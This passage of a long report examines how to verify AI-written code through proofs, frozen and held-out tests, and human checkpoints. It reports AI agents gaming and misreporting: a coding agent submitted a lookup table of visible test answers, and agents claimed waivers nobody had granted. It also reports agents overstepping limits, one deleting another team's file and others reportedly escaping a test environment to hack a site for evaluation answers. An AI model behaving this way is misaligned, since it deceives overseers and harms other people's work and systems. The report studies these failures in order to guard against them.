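- the programs that read the input and print the verdict;
- the tools that protect the specifications.

Philipp knows of three errors in the front end of the version of Verus used, each of which allows a proof of a false statement about an ordinary program. In such a case, z3 answers the query correctly and the certificate is valid, but the query is a wrong translation of the statement. Philipp's own checkers avoid this problem because the Isabelle versions confirm their results. A company that verified its refund program with Verus would have no such second check on the translation.

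Independent review was essential even with these formal checks. To check the last part of Verus's translation, agents wrote a formal description of the intermediate language and a validator based on it. The description failed four of six reviews, although the validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a false query that the system validated and certified because two programs interpreted the same symbol differently. The reviewers were other agents, nearly all from the same model, and Philipp recommends adding a second model family.

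#### Errors in solvers, checkers and standards

While testing the system, Philipp's agents found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. One of z3's errors concerns sets. Suppose a set *B* contains only numbers from 0 to 3, includes 0, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 reports that no such set exists. Another solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw an earlier condition, so it gave a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given.

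The errors in the proof checkers are more troubling, because a checker is supposed to catch a solver's mistakes. One checker, lrat-check, accepts a final contradiction that has no hints. In the example with *x* and *y*, it would let an AI skip step 5 and assert step 6. Another checker follows an old programming convention and reads the number 010 as 8, so it finds a contradiction between two conditions that concern different variables.

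These checkers were ordinary programs with no proof of correctness. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all the false certificates. Kleppmann's confidence in proof checking therefore seems justified for verified checkers, but being small is not enough to make a checker reliable.

Published standards contained errors too, so a specification copied faithfully from one can still need correction. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for solver queries, one operation's definition has a misplaced parenthesis and can't be read as written. Another definition, taken literally, gave different results from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs. Philipp's specifications follow the evidently intended meaning and record each departure from the standard's text.

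### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied proof to software that people had already written. They started from fuzz tests, which run part of a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and report any crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned these tests into proofs that cover every input up to a limit, rather than only a sample.

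Anthropic's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program that includes all its library code in one file and runs in a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

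The guarantee doesn't cover other parts of the libraries, larger inputs or programs with several threads. It also doesn't show that the output is right, since a refund library that always returned €21 could meet the same requirement. Where Claude had to fix a bug before proving the property, the proof applies to the corrected code, so users of an older version don't benefit until they update.

Claude still found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both report that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. No person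 could review that much proof, and the checker makes such a review unnecessary.

The project could cover so many libraries in a few weeks partly because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. A requirement about correct output needs a separate specification for each library. For example, Claude proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

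Working with compiled programs also means that the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. Philipp's SPARK proofs concern the source code, so a compiler error could still produce a faulty program. But a proof about a compiled program covers only that compiled version, and most servers and laptops don't have RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first complete proof for one program on x86, a type of processor that is much more common but harder to model.

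### How strong the case for proof is

The main advantage of a proof is that it covers every input, whereas the test suites that Egashira and colleagues studied often missed defects because they tried too few combinations of inputs. Proof also avoids much of the trouble with correlated failure, since a proof checker doesn't share the generator's training data or tend to accept the same mistakes. However, the two can still share a specification if the generator wrote it.

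A specification can include timing, a property that critics often say proofs ignore. Timing matters because encryption code can compute the right result and still reveal a secret key if it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. In the SPARK project, Philipp had to test for this with separate measuring tools. But Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental encryption library written by AI models, comes with proofs that its code computes the right function and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data. These proofs use a model of each processor's instructions, so they depend on that model being accurate.

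Formal specifications can also cover the security properties of a whole protocol. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal. They proved, among other things, that the code authenticates the participants and that somebody who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Philipp's SPARK modules had no proofs of this kind. These examples suggest that properties go unproved mostly because people didn't choose to specify them, and only partly because of limits in the method.

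Some requirements are hard to state formally. Philipp's agents also built a messaging program, and no proof obligation could express whether its interface was smooth or pleasant to look at. Most of what makes a report accurate and fair is also hard to formalize. For example, a proof can't show that a table includes the right figures, even if it shows that they add up.

The effort required was once the decisive objection to formal verification. Tolmach and Klaus note that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what to prove and redo part of that work whenever the requirements change. This is clearly worthwhile for an encryption library that millions of people use for years, but a few good tests will usually be the better choice for a web page that changes every week.

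### When a specification is easier to review than the code

Proof saves human effort only if people can review the specification more easily than the program. This works best when the specification is short and leaves out how the result is achieved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme example: Claude spent 11 days writing a proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The statement fits on one line, and a reader needs only school mathematics to understand it.

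| Project | What people have to review or trust | What AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A one-line statement | 13 million lines of proof |
| Signal | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model | About 6.5 million lines of proof |
| Philipp's fast checker for certificates like the one above | About 300 lines of specification | 7,677 lines of Rust code and proof |
| Refund function | One formula | One formula in code |

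Signal's ratio is impressive, but 26,000 lines are still a lot to review. The difficulty depends largely on whether the reader can connect the lines to something familiar. The central claim about Philipp's certificate checker is that if it accepts a certificate, the clauses can't all be true. A reader can judge that claim without knowing how the checker works. By contrast, the specification that failed four reviews, which described Verus's intermediate language, had almost 1,000 lines, and its correctness depended on many details of another program.

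A specification offers little advantage when it has to repeat the program's calculation, as the refund formula does. Someone who misses the extra day in the code could easily miss it in the specification too. The employee does better to write down consequences of the contract, such as that a customer who cancels on the last day gets nothing and that each further day of use reduces the refund by one day's price. The AI's formula satisfies the second requirement but not the first. The two requirements together determine the refund for every day, and the employee can check each directly against the contract.

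## Using frozen tests, held-out tests and reference implementations

A test covers far fewer cases than a proof, but somebody who knows the contract can write one in minutes. The employee's refund test, with the finance team as its owner, could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Price and period | €30 for 30 days |
| Day of cancellation | 10 |
| Expected refund | €20 |
| Source of the expected refund | The contract clause that counts the cancellation day as used |
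| Who can change the case | The finance team |

The AI's code returns €21, so it fails this *frozen test*. But the AI can see the expected answer, so it could add a line that returns €20 for day 10 and keep the wrong formula for every other day. A *held-out test*, which the AI never sees, would catch this by checking a cancellation on day 17, for which the contract gives €13 and the AI's formula gives €14.

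### Four sources of the right answer

Software testers call the source of the right answer an *oracle*. The table compares four kinds.

| Oracle | Refund example | What it protects against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen visible test | The case for day 10 | A misread requirement, or a generator that edits tests to suit its code | Code fitted to the visible cases |
| Held-out test | The case for day 17 | Code fitted to the visible cases | Errors on inputs that nobody chose |
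| Published known-answer vectors | Worked examples from a regulator, if the law set the refund rule | A misreading of a public standard | Cases the publisher left out, or code that stores the published answers |
| Independent implementation | The spreadsheet the finance team used before | Errors on inputs for which nobody wrote down an answer | Errors that both programs share |

Known-answer vectors are pairs of inputs and correct outputs that accompany a standard. They exposed the FrodoKEM encoding error that the proofs missed. A generator can read them and may have seen them in training, so they are visible tests, though their source is unusually good.

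With an independent implementation, a tester can generate thousands of cancellations, run both programs on each, and look for differences. Here the AI's refund would be one day's price too high every time. But some differences aren't errors. If a customer pays €10.05 for 30 days and cancels on day 15, the exact refund is €5.025, which one program may round to €5.03 and the other to €5.02. Somebody has to decide which is right, or whether both are acceptable.

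The two programs must also have separate origins, because a spreadsheet the AI built from its own plan would give €21 too. Even programs with separate origins may share mistakes, as those in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

### How much a visible test suite can overstate

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a coding agent's score on visible tests can exceed the quality of its program. It gives agents 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and a visible test suite in which each test checks one feature. A held-out suite, which the agent never sees, tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may require all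 three in one query.

The specification says that the program must handle such combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. A reference implementation passes both suites, which shows that the tasks are possible. The measure is the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents' visible scores were nearly perfect in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps between the two scores of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding system searched for solutions.

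Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 to 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a team can't use the trend to predict the gap on its own project. It still has good reason to trust visible tests less as a program grows.

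### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", after the tendency of AI systems to raise a measured score without achieving the goal behind it. In one of their runs, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looks them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

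Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately without building what the features needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues accept that this kind of failure isn't deliberate.

Ordinary bugs can also cause a gap, even when the system hasn't been optimized to pass the visible tests. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a test that combines four features passes only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), which is 14 points below the pass rate for a test of one feature.

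The benchmark includes a real program with almost exactly this gap, a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that nobody had tuned to SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as ones that call a function with too many arguments. The test suite that had guided its development contained only valid programs.

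The gap therefore measures how much a visible score overstates the product's quality, but it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat. The cause hardly matters for a release decision, since users get a broken database whether the agent cheated or left work unfinished. It matters more for the remedy. More visible tests may help an agent that left work unfinished, but an agent that games tests can game the new ones too. When the researchers added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. The database result is less precise than it looks, because that task has only 11 held-out tests.

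### How often current agents cheat

SpecBench's main runs used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer results measure cheating directly. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data.

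| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The definition of cheating is broad, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

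Cheating rates differ nearly eightyfold between the top and bottom of the table, so the choice of model matters. But these rates don't translate directly into a rate of faulty software, because much of this cheating has nothing to do with tests. Cheating can also go unnoticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates from its own evaluations as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

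### Keeping held-out tests hidden

A test isn't held out if the agent can open the folder it's in. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it wasn't meant to have. InternetUA reports an extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

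The pipeline should therefore store held-out tests where the agent's account can't read them and run them after the agent has stopped. It should also keep test details out of error messages, because a message such as "expected €13, got €14" reveals the case. Even a plain "fail" gives the agent some information, so a held-out test becomes less reliable the more often the pipeline uses it.

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a development system that keeps its acceptance tests on sealed cards. A fresh evaluator with no information about the implementation uses the cards to try the product as a customer would. Roy saw 38 tests by the code's author pass while the feature failed completely, and so considers such tests insufficient.

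### Why inputs are easier to find than answers

A test has to *trigger* a fault and *detect* it. It triggers the fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detects it if its expected answer also exposes the difference. The AI's own refund tests trigger the fault for every day they cover but never detect it.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* measured how often tests triggered faults and how often they detected them, using 6,066 faults chosen from AI-written Python programs because they were hard to find. The researchers assembled suites of AI-written tests to score as well as possible on standard measures of thoroughness, such as the share of a program's lines they run. These suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%.

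The same study measured the ceiling of about 30% mentioned earlier, after models had rewritten the expected answers without seeing the code. The rate for the best combination of model and task set rose from 1% to 28.6%, but the average gain was only about 6.6 percentage points. The study used mostly small models and deliberately difficult faults, so these rates will not carry over to other projects. But better expected answers, such as the finance team's €20, would clearly have helped more than additional test inputs.

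The researchers took their correct answers from a reference implementation and counted any program that behaved differently as faulty. They acknowledge that a bug in the reference would make correct programs look wrong.

### Using the product for real work

When right answers are scarce, another option is to give the program a real job whose success is easy to recognize. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude agents rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, without looking at or running the originals. The agents listed the features in each manual, wrote tests for them, and then wrote the code. They could also use the original projects' published tests.

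One of the programs, *make*, builds software by following a file of instructions. The new version passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 rounds of AI audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers then used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including the database PostgreSQL. These builds exposed many missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

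Those packages made a better test because their authors had never seen the agents' reading of the manual, and because real builds use many features together. The refund company could similarly run last year's cancellations through the new code and compare the results with what the finance team paid. This would reveal the extra day at once, provided the team had followed the contract.

The text viewer *less* accepted eleven options and then ignored them. The fault went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review that sorts tests by how strongly they exercise a feature. One simple way to do this is to ask whether each test would still pass if the feature did nothing.

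The agents also often skipped a feature and claimed that somebody had waived it, when the plan contained no waiver and the human operator had not approved one. A pipeline should therefore count a skipped test as a failure unless the test's owner has recorded a waiver somewhere the agents can't write.

On random input, the finished AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the originals and often more so, though they were more likely to hang. The agents could write good programs, but their own tests couldn't show when the programs were complete. The result also shows that even a long-established reference program can have bugs.

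### How much a run of passes proves

Held-out tests can also put a limit on the remaining risk. Suppose a program fails on a share *f* of real cases. If a team draws *n* cases at random, they all pass with probability (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. To be 95% confident, the team looks for the value of *f* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*. If all *n* cases pass, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 cases, the limit is 1%. As a check, a program that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. If one of the 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

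The rule works only if the cases are independent and drawn at random from the program's actual use. A test author who makes up 300 monthly subscriptions learns nothing about yearly ones, such as the €60,000 subscription whose refund was too large for a 32-bit number. If the 300 cases are 30 small variations on each of 10 basic cases, and the variations on each basic case always pass or fail together, the team effectively has 10 cases and a limit of about 26%.

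The rule also fails when test cases are reused. If the AI has seen the cases, or the team has revised the code until it passes them, a pass is weak evidence that the code handles other cases correctly. And if the expected answers are wrong, 300 passes show only that the code contains the same mistake.

Even when the rule holds, it may not give the assurance a team needs. An error that affects one cancellation in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 300 cases, which is acceptable for a small overpayment but not for an error that exposes a customer's bank details. The limit also applies only to the program the team tested, not to the next program the same AI writes. To judge the AI itself, the team needs to test it on a random sample of tasks.

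### When the expected answer is wrong

Human experts also make mistakes in expected answers, even when they know that others will rely on their work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a program could check. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. The specialists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and after they corrected these, only one of Astra's apparent failures remained.

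Two other problems left a convention open, and Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept the agents' choices. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading also revealed broken evaluations in established physics benchmarks.

Software tests can also reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the review. A year later, tests for 26 of the 500 were found to accept wrong solutions.

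Wrong tests account for a growing share of failures as generators improve. Suppose 4% of a team's expected answers are wrong, independently of the generator's errors. If the generator errs on 20% of tasks, only about one failure in seven is caused by a wrong test alone. If it errs on 2%, the share rises to about two in three. So the better the generator, the more seriously a team should take its disagreement with a test. This applies mainly to questions the generator can answer from the information it has, such as a physics calculation, and not to the €20, which a model has no basis to dispute if it hasn't been given the contract.

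Tests that accept wrong work are harder to find than tests that reject correct work, because nobody objects to a pass. Teams should therefore check tests before freezing them. Zhang and colleagues did this for existing benchmarks by running each official test on several solutions, some correct and some deliberately broken. The test had to accept the correct solution, reject at least one other, and give the same results in three runs. They also deleted one of the test's checks to see whether the result for any solution changed, and they decided by hand every case where the result differed from the intended one. For the refund, the finance team could run its cases on one program that follows the contract and one that pays for the extra day.

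### Disputing and correcting a frozen test

A generator that believes a test is wrong needs a way to say so. Otherwise it can only fail or fit its code to the wrong answer, as Claude Sonnet often did in Ghosh's experiment. The following procedure lets it object without being able to edit the test:

1. The generator files an objection that names the test, gives its own answer, and quotes the passage in the contract or standard that supports it. The test stays in force, and the change can't merge.
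2. The host reruns the approved copy several times, in case the result varies or the test environment is faulty.
3. The test's owner works out the answer again from the source, preferably without looking at either number. For a costly error, a second person does the same.
4. The owner decides. If the test is right, the generator has to change the code. If it is wrong, the owner corrects it. If the source allows several answers, the owner either accepts them all or asks somebody with the authority to choose one.
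5. The owner runs the corrected test on a program known to be right and one known to be wrong, then records the old answer, the new answer and the reason.
6. The host reruns earlier releases against the corrected test, and the owner checks related tests for the same mistake.

In the Linux project, the manual, the original project's tests and the original program sometimes conflicted. When the manual and tests didn't settle a question, the human operator could run the original program and decide which behavior to follow. Without that decision, agents can undo one another's work. One audit flagged the search program *grep* for accepting a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as "no limit". An agent changed the code, and the next audit led to the change being reversed.

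The generator can't flag a faulty held-out test, because it has never seen the test. The owner should therefore review each held-out failure before the pipeline attributes it to the code. If deciding whether the test or the code is wrong requires showing the case to the generator, the case becomes a visible test, and the owner has to write a new held-out test to replace it.

The AI could have a good objection to the finance team's test if the company rewrote its contract to count the cancellation day as unused. The AI would write code that pays €21, fail the test for day 10, and quote the new clause. The finance team would recalculate the refund and change €20 to €21. They would then find that the held-out case for day 17 also needs to change, from €13 to €14. Customers who signed the old contract would still be owed €20 for cancelling on day 10, so the team would have to keep the old cases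 and add the contract's start date to every test.

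## Placing checkpoints that people own

The finance team can settle a dispute over the refund test because it knows the contract and has the authority to apply it. Nobody could review every change that closely. More than 30,000 changes land each day in Anthropic's main repository, and spending ten minutes on each would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. A pipeline can therefore send only some decisions to a person. The best ones to send are those that depend on what the organization wants or on who may accept a risk on its behalf.

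### One question for the finance team

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a Salesforce team that used AI agents to build a mobile application designer. At first, the team sent nearly every open question to an engineer. Most of these questions, such as which command runs the tests, could be answered from the code or its history, so the engineer ended up looking things up for the agents. The team then separated lookups, which evidence can settle, from judgments, which need a decision. Agents now answer the lookups and must cite what they found, while people make the judgments.

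One feature let users remove the link between a property and a data field. The agents answered every question about it from the code except whether removing the link should clear the whole value or keep any fixed part of it. The team chose to clear everything. That contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the success criteria and the tests before implementation continued. A second piece of work needed no human answer.

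Two work items in a company's own account can't show how often an agent treats a question that needs judgment as one it can look up. The refund AI made a similar mistake when it filled the gap in the request on its own instead of asking.

For the refund, a person has to answer only whether the day of cancellation counts as used. An agent with access to the contract could treat this as a lookup and quote the clause, but an agent that has only the request can't find the answer and has to ask.

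Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sets rules for such interruptions. Each one should name what is at stake, ask a question that a person can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide. The refund question could look like this:

| Part of the request | Refund example |
|---|---|
| What is at stake | One day's price on every early cancellation |
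| Question | Does the day of cancellation count as used? |
| Options | Used (€20 for day 10) or unused (€21) |
| Why the AI can't decide | The request doesn't say, and the AI doesn't have the contract |
| Who answers | The finance team |
| Evidence required | The clause that supports the answer |

The table leaves out the AI's recommendation. Jarmak also suggests having people sometimes commit to their own answer before they see the agent's, and that is the better rule here. If the agent's answer is "unused", it sounds reasonable, and a busy employee might agree without opening the contract. Asking for the clause also helps, because it's harder to name the right one without looking than to tick a box confirming a review.

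### Four decisions to reserve for people

| Decision | Refund example | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the specification | Count the cancellation day as used | The contract clause and a few worked refunds |
| Change an anchor | Replace €20 with €21 after the contract changes | Both answers and the new clause |
| Grant an exception | Release the code while one refund test still fails | The failing test, the customers affected and an end date |
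| Release what can't be undone | Pay the customers | The exact version of the code, the total to be paid and the test results |

These decisions are rare compared with code changes, and a person can make each of them before any harm occurs. Approving the specification usually matters most, because the code and the tests both follow from it. Experienced developers already keep this kind of decision for themselves. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 99 of them about their work with coding agents. Fifteen respondents described agents as unsuitable for business rules or work that needs knowledge of the field, and only two described them as suitable. Twelve said agents can't replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they can.

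Exceptions need an owner because people ask for them under pressure. Jarmak points out that a gate without exceptions can be dangerous when the harm from delay outweighs the risk, and that a gate soon becomes optional if nobody records its exceptions. The record should show who granted the exception, why, what it covers, what evidence was available and what has to happen next.

The checkpoint for an irreversible action has to come before the action, since a review after a mistaken payment can only document the mistake. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, however good the agent's record. For other actions, a team can give the agent more freedom one type of action at a time, because hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords.

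The approval record that justifies such freedom is easy to misread. One practitioner article that Jarmak cites suggests letting an agent act alone once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, but it offers no measurements to support that figure. A small sample also leaves the true approval rate uncertain. If people approve nine of ten proposals unchanged, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 100%, compared with 82% to 95% if they approve 90 of 100. Corrections have to count against the agent too. If a reviewer approves every database query after fixing which customer it applies to, the approval rate is 100% even though every query was wrong.

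A checkpoint also needs a person who can really decide. Jarmak takes four conditions for this from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence in time, exercise their own judgment, and intend to check for the risk in question. An employee who has to clear 100 approvals in a morning may meet the first two conditions but is unlikely to exercise their own judgment on each one.

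### How people review AI work now

Often-quoted figures about human review are weaker evidence than they look. Roy, for example, cites Huang and colleagues to report that 69% of professional developers carefully review every change an agent makes and that 75% read every line. The 69% is nine of the 13 developers whom Huang's team watched working for 45 minutes each.

All nine were working in their own area of expertise. Three of the other four had unfamiliar tasks and let the agent write the code while they watched its decisions and what the program did. The fourth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing system. The survey of 99 developers didn't measure how much of the code they read, so it provides no clear basis for the 75% figure.

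*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) studied vibe coding, in which people describe what they want, run the result and ask for changes, often without reading the code. It drew on 101 blog posts, articles and reports, which contained 132 passages about checking. Of those passages, 36% described skipping checks, 18% trusting the AI uncritically and 10% handing checking back to the AI that wrote the code. These are shares of passages, so they don't show how widespread such carelessness is among developers.

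The selection also favored careless work, because the researchers looked for accounts of vibe coding, with signs such as little or no testing, and excluded experienced developers who kept up critical checks. Roy and a later review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), still present the 36% as a share of practitioners, though the review notes that the evidence consists of perceptions.

A survey by members of the same team gives better evidence. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) questioned 162 people who vibe code, split equally among professionals, novices and people with no programming background. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check it had no programming background.

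People in every group, including professionals, tended to agree that they relied on the AI to find or fix its own mistakes, with a median answer of 4 on a five-point scale. The median for skipping checks altogether was 2. Agreement doesn't show how often people do these things, and they may describe themselves as more careful than they are. But the result suggests that handing checks back to the same AI is ordinary practice.

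People who spent more time coding without AI also checked AI-written code more often. Once the analysis accounted for such differences in practice, being a professional no longer predicted checking. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that people will check less as they write less code themselves.

### Why reading every change works badly

Whether a review is useful depends on how well the reviewer can judge the work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this into a measure that they call verifiability. If *s* is a person's verdict on an AI's output and *y* is the correct verdict, then

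verifiability = E[*A*(*s*, *y*)],

where *A* measures how well the two verdicts agree and E is the average over outputs and tasks. The measure depends on the reader as well as the output. The refund code is highly verifiable for somebody who has the contract and hardly verifiable for somebody who has only the plan.

Plain accuracy is a poor choice for *A*, as it is for AI verifiers, because approving everything earns a high score when most changes are correct. A team should therefore measure agreement separately on defective and correct changes.

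AI-written tests don't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Wang and colleagues argue that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the reviewer also has to check whether the tests capture the intent. In the refund example, the reviewer has to question every €21 in the test file as well as the formula.

Roy would stop reading every line of code and rely on tests strict enough that the code can remain a black box. This can save a lot of reading, but only if the expected answers come from outside the pipeline. Wang and colleagues agree that tests are valuable when they record a requirement once, so that people don't have to check it repeatedly.

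Reading large volumes of AI-written code may also make people worse at it. Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Code*, a research workshop report, that reviewers of very large AI-written changes miss subtle faults because of fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. They report no measurements of these effects.

Most of the measured evidence in Jarmak's review, which covers 164 scholarly works, comes from other settings:

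- In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that making participants think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance, while explanations of the advice did not. Participants liked the most effective methods least.
- Rosbach and colleagues found in 2024 that time pressure made automation-bias errors in pathology more severe, though no more frequent.
- Tang and colleagues studied 28 developers in 2024. When told that code was AI-generated, they searched and verified more and repaired it better, but their mental workload rose.

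None of these studies followed people through a day of approving an agent's work. Approval fatigue with coding agents is plausible, but its size is unknown. A team can check its own records for signs of fatigue, such as approvals made within seconds or by people who never opened the test results. Neither sign proves carelessness, because an expert may recognize a safe change at a glance.

Jarmak describes a 2025 study in which Kale and colleagues tested ways to detect agents that misbehaved covertly. Having people review only the cases that an automated monitor had flagged, instead of overseeing everything, improved detection by about 15% at a 1% false alarm rate. The test didn't involve ordinary code review, so the gain may not carry over to it. With 30,000 changes a day, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 300 false alarms, which would take 50 hours to review at ten minutes each.

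### How many changes to sample

A monitor can miss whole types of defect, so people also need to read some changes chosen at random. Suppose a share *p* of changes is defective and the reviewer notices a share *q* of the defects. Each change the reviewer reads then has a probability *pq* of revealing a defect, which takes the place of the failure rate in the earlier calculation for held-out tests. For a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, the number of changes to read must be at least

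ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *pq*).

If 2% of changes are defective, the results are:

| Share of defects the reviewer notices | Changes to read |
|---|---|
| All | 149 |
| Half | 299 |
| One in ten | 1,497 |

A team that assumes its reviewer notices every defect will be overconfident. If the reviewer notices half of them, reading 149 changes gives only a 78% chance of finding a defect.

Random samples are good for discovering that a problem exists and estimating its size, but poor for removing it. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 defects, and a reviewer notices half the defects in the changes they read. The reviewer would find about three defects by reading a random sample of 299 changes and about ten by reading all 1,000.

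Reading can remove more defects if the team knows where they tend to occur. If one payment change in ten is defective, the reviewer who notices half the defects needs to read only 59 of them for a 95% chance of finding a defect. The sample should still include some changes that nobody considers risky, because the team may be wrong about where the risks are.

Some errors can't be found by reviewing a larger sample. If the reviewer of the refund code has only the AI's plan to check it against, *q* is zero for the extra day, so the chance of finding that error is also zero.

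### Work without a specification or a decisive test

Suppose the refund company asks its AI to design a better cancellation policy. No formula or test can show that the design is right. The same is true of many research findings, software designs and evaluations of AI models. Wang and colleagues suggest presenting such work in a form that people can judge, such as a preview of a web page or a short account of how an analysis handled missing data. This makes review easier, but the AI may have written the account, so the reviewer still has to treat it as a claim that needs checking.

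If people set the criteria before they see a draft, a persuasive draft is less likely to influence how they judge it. For example, before anyone sees a proposed refund policy, its owner could write down that complaints must not rise, refunds must stay within a set budget and customers must be able to work out their refund themselves. The owner should also say what result would lead the company to drop the policy. Similarly, people evaluating an AI model can choose the tasks, scoring and comparison before they run the evaluation.

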